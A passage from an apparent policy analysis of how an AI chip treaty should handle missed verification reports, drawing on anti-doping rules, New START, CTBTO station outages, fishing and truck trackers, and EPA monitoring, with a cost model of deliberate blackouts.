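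A chip treaty could adopt both halves of this approach. If it capped a state's total computation, the verifier could count silent chips as if they had run at full speed, and replace the estimate if better evidence arrived. A fleet of 100,000 chips with 25 failures a day and a week for each repair would have about 175 silent chips at a time. Counting them at full speed would use up less than 0.2 per cent of the fleet's capacity, which an honest state could easily accept. A cheating state would gain nothing under the cap by silencing its chips. But the method does not work for a ban on a particular kind of training, because estimating how much a chip computed does not show what it computed.

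### Counting missed reports

Anti-doping rules penalise missed tests without presuming that the athlete took drugs. Top athletes must say where testers can find them during a chosen 60-minute slot each day. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who misses a test or fails to file this information a total of three times within twelve months commits a violation. A tribunal can reduce the usual two-year ban to one year if the athlete was less at fault. For each missed test, the rules presume that the athlete was negligent, but the athlete can try to prove otherwise.

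The sprinter Christian Coleman, the 2019 world champion over 100 metres, received a two-year ban in 2020 for three whereabouts failures. Nobody had to show that he had used a banned drug. In 2021 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut the ban to 18 months. It noted that he had been close to home during the last missed test and could have returned in time if the tester had phoned, although the rules did not require a call. A chip verifier could easily send a second challenge before recording a miss.

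A three-strikes rule like the one for athletes would not work if applied to each chip, because a state has so many chips that some honest ones would reach three misses by chance. If every missed daily report counted, a single fault that took a week to repair would be enough for three strikes. Suppose instead that each fault counts as one miss, however long the repair takes. If hardware faults were the only cause of silence, each of the 100,000 chips would average about 0.09 misses a year, and about 11 honest chips would reach three within a year. If innocent causes of every kind gave each chip a 1 per cent chance of a new miss every day, about 70,000 honest chips would reach three within a year.

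A three-strikes rule makes more sense for outages that affect a whole site. A state that averages one innocent outage a year would have three or more in about 8 per cent of years. If the average is one every ten years, the figure falls to about 0.02 per cent. The rule would therefore give states a strong reason to build reliable sites, and a fourth or fifth outage would be hard to excuse. But a state that intends to cheat can plan on two outages without a penalty.

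### New START and the limits of a clear rule

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It allowed an accuser to rely on the breach of a plain duty, whereas SALT II required proof that concealment was deliberate. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal account, describes one such accusation.

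Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States ended its part in the pause in June 2022 and announced an inspection that August. Within a day, Russia had exempted all its facilities from inspection, citing a clause on temporary exemptions. It argued that American travel and visa restrictions prevented Russian inspectors from making their own visits. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to begin.

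In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had breached its duties to allow inspections and to hold the commission's meeting within the required time. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, Washington argued that the exemption clause covered specific problems at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. AFP's *US says Russia not complying with last remaining nuclear treaty* (2023) noted that the department did not accuse Moscow of having too many warheads. The department thought Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

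A rebuttable presumption would have hurt the United States here. Unless Russia proved its innocence, the United States would have had to accuse it of exceeding the warhead limit, which US analysts thought was probably false. The United States instead accused Russia only of refusing inspections and failing to hold the commission's meeting, charges it could support without revealing any intelligence.

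Russia disputed whether it was obliged to allow the inspections, but did not deny that it had refused them. On 8 February the Foreign Ministry said that concessions would be "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until Washington gave up its hostile policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Bugos (2023) reports in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* that Russia also accused the United States of wrongly excluding 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers from its totals. Russia called American requests to visit its bases "openly cynical", alleging that Ukraine had tried to strike the same bases with American help. Washington rejected each claim and said that Russian inspectors had visas and could fly in.

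On 21 February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Bugos notes that the treaty had no provision for suspension. A week later Russia stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required. It promised to respect the limits on weapons.

The United States called Russia's suspension of New START invalid and responded with countermeasures, acts that would normally break an obligation but that international law permits to bring another state back into compliance. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four: starting in March, the United States withheld its twice-yearly data, and in June it stopped sending notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and declined to provide telemetry. It described the measures as proportionate and reversible.

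The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) made separate findings against Russia for continuing to refuse inspections, commission meetings, notifications, data updates and talks on exchanging telemetry. The department could not determine whether Russia had complied with the limit on warheads. It was highly confident that there had been no large-scale breach in 2024, but thought that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, and two more would have put it over the limit.

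A verifier can limit what it suspects of silent chips by considering how many there are and how long they have been silent. At the chip speeds the MIRI draft estimates, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours to complete the smallest training run that the draft bans, while ten would need more than three years. An hour's silence from 10,000 chips could not hide a whole banned run, although an operator might save its work and continue during the next outage.

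Andrey Baklitskiy, an arms control researcher whom Bugos quotes, called Russia's suspension of New START "a political decision" that followed from bad relations, so it would be unfair to blame the treaty's wording. The war in Ukraine would have strained any verification rule. But the dispute shows that a state can reject a finding of breach, accept the consequences and carry on, so an AI chip treaty has to provide a penalty serious enough to deter that.

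The American countermeasure, withholding data in return, is proportionate but leaves both sides knowing less. It would be especially awkward for chips, because if one government stopped its own reports when another's data centres went silent, neither could check whether the other was keeping to the treaty's limits. A chip treaty could instead specify a response that leaves monitoring in place, such as suspending sales of new chips to the silent state.

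New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump made no formal response, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump called the treaty a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated", according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Neither country had used its right to inspect the other's bases for almost six years, because inspections never resumed after a pause that both had agreed to.

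## What happens if the operator gets time for repair?

The main argument for a grace period, in which the operator can restore reporting without penalty, is that missed reports will be common. A state with 100,000 chips and 25 hardware failures a day will miss some reports every day, and most of the causes will be faults that a technician can find. A verifier that made an accusation each time would soon lose credibility, and governments usually find it hard to withdraw a public accusation. An operator who has a week to fix the problem can also admit on the first day that somebody forgot to renew a certificate, because the admission has few consequences.

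Waiting also gives the verifier information. The state in the earlier example has 50 innocent site outages and one deliberate blackout in 50 years. Suppose its engineers repair 95 per cent of the innocent outages within a week, and the blackout lasts longer than that. Only two or three innocent outages would then last more than a week, so the chance that an outage is deliberate rises from 2 per cent at the start to about 29 per cent after a week. But an operator who knows the deadline can end its blackout on the sixth day, which would look to the verifier like a prompt repair.

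### What the clause has to settle

A clause that simply allowed "seven days for repair" would cause arguments because it would leave open when the seven days begin, who must notify whom, whether the chip may run in the meantime, what counts as a repair, and whether successive repair periods add up.

How long a chip can stay silent depends on when the grace period starts. If a chip reports at noon each day and stops at 12:01 p.m., the verifier won't notice until noon the next day. A seven-day grace period counted from the missed report would then allow almost eight days of silence, or almost 14 if the chip reported only once a week. Counting from the last valid report removes the extra time, but with weekly reports the grace period would end just as the verifier noticed the fault, so a short grace period requires frequent reports.

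The operator will usually be the first to know about a cut cable, and the verifier will usually be the first to know that its own server has crashed. Each should have to tell the other about the fault through a channel that doesn't use the same cable. An operator should not lose repair time because of a fault in the verifier's equipment.

The hardest point to negotiate is whether the chip may keep running during the repair period. If it must stop, an honest operator with a broken cable loses computing time, just as it would under automatic shutdown. But letting the chip run would allow a cheating operator to compute unobserved for the whole period. A treaty could let the chip run only while a power meter or an inspector provides other evidence of what it is doing, or only at a speed too low for large training runs.

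The clause should require the operator to prove a repair by sending a new report, along with the missing ones if the chip could store them securely. If a chip will never report again, the operator should have to show it to inspectors. Otherwise, the operator could claim that working chips were beyond repair and keep using them.

If every valid report resets the clock, a chip can stay silent for six days, report on the seventh and start again. It would be unmonitored for most of the year without ever exceeding its limit. The drafters also have to decide whether to count silent days for each chip, each site or the whole state.

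### Repair rules for boats and trucks

Regulators already have rules for monitoring equipment that breaks at sea or on the road. The European Union requires larger fishing vessels to carry a tracker that reports their position by satellite. Under Implementing Regulation 404/2011, a monitoring centre that had received nothing from a vessel for 12 hours had to tell the master. The master then had to send the vessel's position every four hours by other means. The vessel could finish its trip, but it could not normally leave port again until the authorities were satisfied that the tracker worked. If a vessel went silent in this way more than three times in a year, the authorities had to examine the tracker and investigate whether someone had tampered with it. The EU has since revised its fisheries controls, so some details may have changed.

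Regional fisheries bodies add deadlines for boats that stay at sea. The North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission gives a vessel one month to repair or replace its tracker. After that, the vessel may not start a new trip without a working one. In the western and central Pacific, a vessel may report by hand for 30 days. If automatic reporting has not resumed by then, the country that registered the vessel must order it to stop fishing, stow its gear and return to port.

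Fishing boats have to return to port to land their catch, and the authorities can hold them there. Data centres have no such regular need, and the nearest equivalent would be the operator's need for something from outside, such as replacement chips or, for a fail-closed chip, the next licence.

The American rules for trucks have a shorter deadline. Federal law limits how long truck drivers may drive, and an electronic device in the cab records their hours. If the device malfunctions, the driver must tell the trucking company within 24 hours, and the company has eight days to repair or replace it, according to FMCSA, the federal agency for truck safety. The driver keeps paper logs in the meantime if the device cannot record hours accurately. The driver must also reconstruct the records for the day of the malfunction and the previous seven days, unless they survive elsewhere, according to the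 regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§395.34 ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026).

FMCSA guidance (2022) applies the 24-hour notice and eight-day repair deadlines even to a malfunction that leaves the record of hours accurate. A chip treaty could likewise require a repair even when a power meter shows that a chip that has stopped reporting is idle. Otherwise the verifier would come to depend on the meter alone.

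According to J. J. Keller's *Malfunction procedures*, a company that needs more than eight days for a repair must request an extension within five days of the malfunction. That guide counts the eight days from the driver's notice, but J. J. Keller (2024) allows paper logs only until eight days after the malfunction itself. If a driver took the full 24 hours to give notice, the right to use paper logs would therefore run out a day before the company's repair deadline.

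Paper logs and hand-reported positions are weaker evidence than automatic records because a dishonest driver or captain can invent them. But inspectors can compare a driver's log with fuel receipts and delivery records, and a patrol aircraft can check whether a boat is where its captain says it is. A chip operator's statement about what its chips were doing would need to be checked against other evidence in a similar way.

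Cheating also gives a chip operator a more lasting benefit than it gives a truck driver. A driver who keeps a false log may drive tired for eight days, which is dangerous, but the danger ends when the driver rests. A chip operator keeps the results of whatever it computed while the chips weren't reporting, and can continue training the same model the next time reports stop.

### How much computing fits into the silence?

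Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is roughly 40 per cent of the rated speed of an NVIDIA H100, to allow for the time that chips spend waiting for data and for one another. Then:

operations during the silence = number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × seconds of silence

| Length of silence | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
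| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. In a seven-day grace period, 10,000 chips that had stopped reporting would do about a quarter of that. In a 30-day period, they would pass the threshold on the 29th day. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same chips more than nine months.

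Those laws regulate large models without banning them. The MIRI draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 chips would reach that limit in just under three days. (The earlier figure of 28 hours assumed that the chips ran at almost their full rated speed.) Under such a ban, a week is far too long for a site of this size to go without reporting.

A grace period is safe for one chip, which would need about 79 years to reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations. But about 4,100 chips could reach it in seven days, and about 960 could in 30. The length of the grace period should therefore depend on how many chips stop reporting together. A treaty with this limit might allow a month for a fault in one rack but only a day or two for a site of 10,000 chips. Honest engineers would find the shorter deadline hard to meet, because an outage across a whole building may well take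 longer to repair than a broken chip takes to replace.

### Taking turns

Such limits would still fail if the treaty applied them to each silence separately. Suppose a state divides its 100,000 chips into ten groups and lets each group go silent for seven days, one after another. After 70 days, the silent chips have performed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU threshold, although no chip has exceeded its seven days. If the groups may then repeat the cycle, the state can keep 10,000 chips silent all year and perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations on them, with each chip going silent about five times.

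The verifier would almost certainly notice 10,000 missing chips. But if the clause only counted how many days each chip had been missing, the verifier would have no grounds to act, because every group would come back on time.

A smaller rotation would be harder to see. If each repair took a week, about 175 chips in an honest operator's fleet would be silent at any time. An operator who hid another 175 among them, changing the hidden chips every week, could use those chips to perform 10²⁴ operations in about 165 days. If the grace period were 30 days and operators used all of it, about 750 chips would be silent at any time, and another 750 hidden among them could perform the same number of operations in only 39 days. A longer grace period therefore lets a cheating operator hide more chips among the broken ones, although a verifier with a reliable fault rate would eventually notice that the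 number of silent chips had doubled.

Training a model on a changing set of chips is fairly practical if each group is a building of 10,000 chips. The operator has to copy the training data in advance and then, once a week, move a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the half-trained model. A model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) might need 16 bytes for each during training, or 8 terabytes. An ordinary link of 10 gigabits a second would carry that in under two hours. Developers are used to stopping and restarting training, as Meta did more than 105 times in its OPT-175B run.

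Training on scattered chips is much harder because chips in a large run constantly exchange results, usually over short, fast cables. If the 175 chips were in different buildings, they would spend most of their time waiting. Some methods reduce the waiting. For example, DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets separate groups of chips train for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. The operator could instead choose 175 chips that sit next to each other, but independent faults would not keep clustering in this way, and a verifier who looked at a map of the site might question the pattern.

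Rotation also depends on the lack of a secure record of what each chip did while it wasn't reporting. If the operator had to provide that record before a returning chip's clock could reset, taking turns would gain the operator nothing. Without such a record, the treaty has to limit the total time that chips across the fleet go without reporting.

### The Russian radiation monitors

In August 2019 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) had to wait for data from a host state's equipment, which had stopped transmitting. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and the CTBTO, in Vienna, coordinates a worldwide network of sensor stations to detect them. Some stations draw air through filters to catch radioactive particles. The host state owns and operates each station, much as an operator would run its own monitored chips.

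On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019) reports that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies concluded Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. By 13 August only two of Russia's seven radiation stations were still sending data. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation of the path of any radioactive cloud, and the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* compares that path with the stations' positions.

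| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the cloud | Sending again by 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Not reported |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Not reported |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Not reported |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Perhaps 15–18 August | Yes |
| Peleduy | Apparently by 13 August | Not given | Yes |

Early reports counted four silent stations, probably because the CTBTO had not mentioned any failure at Peleduy. TASS pointed out this omission when the station resumed transmitting.

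*Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reports that the CTBTO immediately contacted the operators of the Dubna and Kirov stations. According to Webb, Russian officials replied that the stations had "communication and network issues". Radiation stations do break down for ordinary reasons. *Key factors that improved Data Availability at IMS RN stations*, by Hamani, Johannsen and colleagues, describes how CTBTO maintenance staff made the network more reliable by working on power supplies, grounding, lightning protection and climate control.

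However, Pollack's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other. The network fault that Russia blamed could still have silenced several stations at once. The timing is stronger evidence against the Russian explanation, because one fault would more naturally have cut off all the stations together. Instead, they stopped on at least two dates, and three of them stopped within about a day of the cloud's simulated arrival. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) also notes that the Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. A deliberate blackout seems the likelier explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial.

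Even so, a state may switch off its monitors to protect a secret that the treaty does not cover, and a verifier who presumed a hidden violation here would probably have been wrong. The treaty bans nuclear explosions, and Pollack thinks a small reactor in the missile's engine blew up, which does not count as one. He suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home, or to keep foreigners from working out the engine's design from the radioactive isotopes released. Russia's weather service later named four isotopes it had detected in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. They confirmed that fission had taken place but, in Pollack's view, revealed little else.

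On 20 August Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling data", meaning that they were sending the data they had not sent during the outage. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) quotes him praising the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators. It is less clear what happened to the data from Dubna and Kirov, the two stations nearest the accident. The CTBTO did not comment that day on the other stations that had stopped transmitting, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019).

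Backfilling is a normal part of the network's design. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, list the requirements for its seismic stations, which detect explosions from ground vibrations. The station or a national data centre must store more than seven days of data in case the link fails. Over 98 per cent of the data must arrive eventually, and over 97 per cent on time. A station could therefore lose about a week of data a year and still meet the standard. Stored data doesn't help, though, if the operator has also switched off the measuring equipment.

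On the day Zerbo announced the two recoveries, Russia gave a different justification. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary for any country", and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. The CTBTO could ask when Russia would repair a network fault, but on Ryabkov's argument Russia had no duty to send data and therefore nothing to repair.

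The law was largely on his side, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first, as Chalmers and Wingo explain in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2024). Until then the network operates provisionally, and in 2019 the CTBTO could request the data but not require it.

The treaty would have helped only somewhat if it had been in force. Its text (CTBTO, 2023) obliges states to provide data from their stations and not to interfere with verification, so Ryabkov could not have called the data voluntary. But it sets no deadline for repairing a station. After a serious breakdown, the head of the secretariat can arrange temporary cover for up to a year if the states directly affected agree. The treaty's 51-state Executive Council can ask a state to fix a problem "within a specified time", but it would have to set that time case by case,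 normally by a two-thirds vote.

The treaty's short deadlines are for suspected violations of its basic obligations, which concern nuclear explosions. A state must answer a direct request for clarification within 48 hours. If the request goes through the Council, the requesting state must receive the answer within 96 hours. A silent station would probably not justify such a request by itself. An on-site inspection needs 30 votes in the Council, and the request for one must be based on data from the network or from a state's own monitoring, which a silent station cannot supply.

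A chip treaty could close this gap by making reports compulsory from the day monitoring starts and by setting the repair deadline in its text. The CTBTO, which could do neither, kept working with the Russian operators. It scheduled an April 2026 training course in Dubna for radiation station staff, organised with the Russian Defence Ministry's monitoring service, according to the CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations*.

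## When does a deliberate blackout pay?

A state that wants to hide forbidden computing has to weigh what it would gain from a deliberate blackout against what it would lose. The default rule affects both, and it also determines what an honest state loses when its equipment fails. A simple model lets us compare the three rules on the same scale.

### One model for all three rules

A blackout pays when

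u × b > c + p × S

Here *b* is the value the state places on the forbidden computing it wants to hide, and *u* is the share of that computing that the silence makes possible. *c* is the loss the silence itself causes the state, for instance in computing time. *S* is the harm a sanction would do to the state, and *p* is the chance that the blackout leads to one.

Honest states have outages too. If *q* is the chance of an outage in a given week, and *h* is the chance that the verifier wrongly punishes the state for it, an honest state should expect to pay this much a week:

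q × (c + h × S)

The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. The value of b is 100, S is 500 and q is 0.02, which is about one outage a year.

| Default rule | u | c | p | h | Gain from a blackout | Expected cost of a blackout | Does it pay? | Honest state's weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for repair | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 60 | Yes | 0.3 |
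| Presumed violation | 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 310 | No | 3.2 |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.05 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 | 130 | No | 1.7 |

If the treaty allows time for repair, the chips keep running, so the state gets the full 100 units of hidden computing. It loses 10 units by going silent and has a one in ten chance of losing another 500, which leaves it 40 units ahead on average. If the treaty presumes a violation, a sanction is six times as likely, and the expected loss far exceeds the gain. Automatic shutdown hardly changes the chance of a sanction, but the chips can do only 5 per cent of the hidden work before their licences run out.

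In this example, allowing time for repair burdens an honest state least but does not deter a deliberate blackout. Requiring shutdown does deter one, and it burdens an honest state about half as much as presuming a violation.

### What would change the ranking?

Each rule stops deterring at a different point. The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| A blackout pays if | Time for repair | Presumed violation | Automatic shutdown |
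|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden computing is worth more than | 60 | 310 | 2,600 |
| The sanction does less harm than | 900 | 150 | Never pays |
| The chance of a sanction is below | 18 per cent | 18 per cent | Never pays |

If a government thought that a secret training run would give it a decisive military lead, it might value the run at 1,000 instead of 100. A rule that presumes a violation when reports stop would then no longer deter it, but shutdown would. The same is true if the state can disregard a sanction, as Russia did when the United States found it in breach of New START. Shutdown deters even if the sanction does no harm, because the state would lose 80 units of computing time to gain 5.

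The advantage of shutdown over allowing time for repair depends on the chips really stopping. If the operator can defeat the off-switch on some of its chips, those chips keep running at full speed through a blackout. The operator gains from a deliberate blackout once it can do this on about 76 per cent of its chips. If one design flaw lets it defeat the off-switch on every chip, shutdown deters no better than allowing time for repair.

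The order of the honest costs can also change. Shutdown costs more than presuming a violation if the verifier wrongly punishes fewer than 15 per cent of innocent outages, instead of 30 per cent. Shutdown has the highest cost of the three if an outage costs more than 155 units, which is plausible where hospitals or banks depend on the chips. The outage rate multiplies all three costs equally, so it cannot change their order unless the rule itself affects how often equipment fails.

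Allowing time for repair needs the smallest correction. If the chance of a sanction rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected cost of a blackout would be 110, more than the operator would gain, while the honest state's expected cost would still be 0.3. A shorter grace period would also work if the operator could complete less than 60 per cent of the hidden computing within it. The operator could then try to spread the work over several blackouts. If it needed five, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a sanction, its total chance of a sanction would be 41 per cent and its expected cost 255. But the chances may not be independent, because a verifier that accepted an excuse once may accept it again.

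The presumption in the example is also harsher than necessary. If the verifier imposed sanctions a third as often, p would be 0.2 and h would be 0.1. A blackout still would not pay, and the honest cost would fall from 3.2 to 1.2, below the cost of shutdown. Cutting the sanction S to a third of its size would have the same effect, since the model depends only on p × S and h × S.

The verifier cannot set p and h independently, because it judges a cheat and an honest state with a broken cable on the same evidence. If it knows only that reports have stopped, it cannot raise one without raising the other. How far apart it can keep them depends on what it can infer from the silence.

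### Why silence looks guilty

Economists have studied a similar problem in sales. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does. He can withhold facts but cannot misstate them, because the buyer can check whatever he says. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time, and Milgrom credits him.

Signed chip reports fit this theory well, because an operator can withhold one but cannot alter it. Suppose five sites have used 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of their chips for forbidden work. The verifier punishes each site according to how much forbidden work it believes the site did. If all five stay silent, the verifier assumes that each used the average, 50 per cent.

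1. The sites at 0 and 25 per cent do better by reporting, so they do.
2. The remaining three average 75 per cent. The site at 50 now does better by reporting.
3. The last two average 87.5 per cent, so the site at 75 reports too.
4. Only the worst site is left, and the verifier knows what its silence means.

The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds a fact only if it is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. By this argument, a chip treaty would hardly need a penalty for silence, because every state whose record was better than the worst would want to report.

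The argument also assumes that reporting has no drawbacks, but a state may fear that its reports would expose military secrets. More importantly, it assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something. A chip verifier can see that no report arrived, but not whether the operator had one to send. Milgrom mentions a version in which the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman has, but does not analyze it.

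Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts that would move their share price but reveal nothing useful to competitors. He answered that investors do not know whether a manager has a forecast. A manager with a bad forecast can therefore stay silent, and investors cannot distinguish him from a manager who has none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. If the test shows low quality, the seller says nothing, and the buyer cannot tell whether the test was inconclusive.

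Even a few genuine outages can give violators considerable cover. If the share of forbidden work at different sites is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and outages silence 2 per cent of sites at random, every site above about 88 per cent will withhold its report. These sites make up roughly 12 per cent of the total and average 94 per cent forbidden work. Including the sites with genuine outages, which average 50, brings the average for all silent sites down to 88. If silent sites are judged by that average, only sites above it gain by withholding their reports. If outages silence 10 per cent of sites, the worst 24 per cent gain by doing so.

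With the same numbers, if a site that has done no forbidden work loses its cable, the verifier judges it as if it had used 88 per cent of its chips for forbidden work. Such extreme scepticism towards silence is fair only if equipment never fails.

Independent evidence about outages discourages sites from faking them and gives a site with a real outage a better chance of proving it. In Dye's later model, from *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors have some chance of learning whether a firm has received information, and firms withhold less as that chance rises. In the chip example with 10 per cent outages, if a power meter or an inspector exposes half of all false outages, the share of sites that hide falls from 24 to about 17 per cent.

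### Air monitors that stop on bad days

American air-pollution monitoring shows what can happen when a regulator is not sceptical enough about missing data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits, but state and local governments run the monitors that check them. If a county breaks the limits, its factories face expensive controls. Each monitor is usually allowed to miss up to 25 per cent of its scheduled readings in a quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that they were like the others.

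In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as an act of political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A nearby monitor in Jersey City went offline three days before the lanes closed and stayed offline for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed a malfunction. If someone switched the monitor off because of the jams, they must have known about them in advance.

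In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more widely whether pollution monitors stop working when local agencies expect high readings. Agencies forecast pollution and issue public alerts before bad days, so the researchers used the alerts to identify when an agency expected a high reading. They compared how often each monitor worked in the week around an alert with how often it worked 11 to 30 days before and after. To check whether a drop might be chance, they repeated the comparison thousands of times with randomly chosen dates in place of the real alerts.

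The Jersey City monitor normally delivered 88 per cent of its readings. Across 21 alerts, that share fell by about 10 percentage points in the week around the alert and by about 28 points on the day of the alert. Only 1.4 per cent of the random comparisons gave a result as extreme.

Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. They flagged 11.7 per cent, or about 159. Chance could have produced up to 68 of these, because the test flags one innocent monitor in 20. Chance would produce as many rises around alerts as falls, but the excess consisted of falls. In the Phoenix area, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Monitors in counties that had already broken the limits were 64 per cent more likely to be flagged than those in other counties in the same state.

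The study used nearby monitors and satellite-based models to estimate pollution on days when the flagged monitors had no readings. Fine-particle pollution was high more often on those days than on days with readings. Unflagged monitors showed no such difference, so most of the agencies were probably not gaming the rule.

EPA officials suggested that agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for periods of high pollution. This might explain a gap before an alert, but the Jersey City readings fell most on the alert day and the day before. It also doesn't easily explain why monitors stopped more often in counties that risked penalties. The study shows a suspicious pattern at certain monitors, but it does not prove that anyone switched off a particular one on purpose.

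Its economic model explains why a tolerance for missing data invites this behaviour. Leaving out a bad reading saves an agency the fine for that reading and the cost of taking it, and adds whatever penalty applies to missing data. The agency will report everything only if

penalty for the first missing reading ≥ cost of a reading + fine for one more violation

The EPA's rule doesn't penalise the first missing readings, so an agency with bad days to hide has no reason to report them all. A grace period for chips has the same weakness if nothing else reveals what the chips did. The danger is greatest if operators can choose which reports to miss. In a related case, Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen.

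The EPA's Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power stations, comes close to applying this assumption. If a plant's monitoring equipment delivers less than 90 per cent of its hourly readings, the regulator fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Mu and colleagues report that this conservative rule is believed to underlie the programme's near-perfect compliance. The earlier suggestion to count silent chips as running at full speed follows the same principle.

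### Ships that turn off their trackers

Many ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their position by radio to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up these signals, which outsiders use to look for illegal fishing. The signals can disappear for innocent reasons as well as deliberate ones. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists three causes of gaps: too many ships transmitting in one place, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and crews switching the device off.

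Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to separate deliberate gaps in ships' transmissions from other gaps. They started with more than 3.7 billion messages sent by fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019, and discarded gaps that were near the coast, in areas with poor satellite reception, or shorter than 12 hours. For each remaining gap, they suspected that the crew had disabled the device if the ship had sent at least 14 messages in the 12 hours before it went silent. A device that stops after working well is more likely to have been switched off than one whose signal was already failing.

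This left 55,368 suspected cases, which hid between 3 and 6 per cent of the fleet's activity. More than 40 per cent of the vessels had at least one. When Welch and colleagues checked the method against known cases, about one in seven of the gaps it labelled deliberate was innocent, and it wrongly labelled just under 4 per cent of all innocent gaps as deliberate. Chip verifiers could similarly check whether a silent chip had been reporting normally until it stopped.

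Some of the gaps look like attempts to hide illegal fishing. Crews switched off their trackers more often near places where cargo ships wait to take on catch at sea, and near the edges of other countries' fishing zones. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, disabled its tracker nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside it.

Other vessels went silent for lawful reasons. Tuna boats did so in waters with many pirates, and trawlers probably did so to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. American trawlers off Alaska hid their grounds this way in one of the most closely managed fisheries in the world, while still reporting to the authorities through a separate tracker that competitors could not receive. In another case, a crew switched off the ship's tracker but left one running on its fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a cargo ship. The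 transfer turned out to be authorised. As with Russia's radiation stations, a party can go silent deliberately without hiding a violation, and backup evidence can clear it.

*Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11 to 16 per cent of unseen fishing activity in that region to deliberately disabled trackers. Technical problems such as poor satellite coverage explain most of the rest. The deliberate share could be higher or lower for AI chips, but two differences suggest it would be higher: data centres have better connections than fishing boats, and states have more to hide.

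### Random checks

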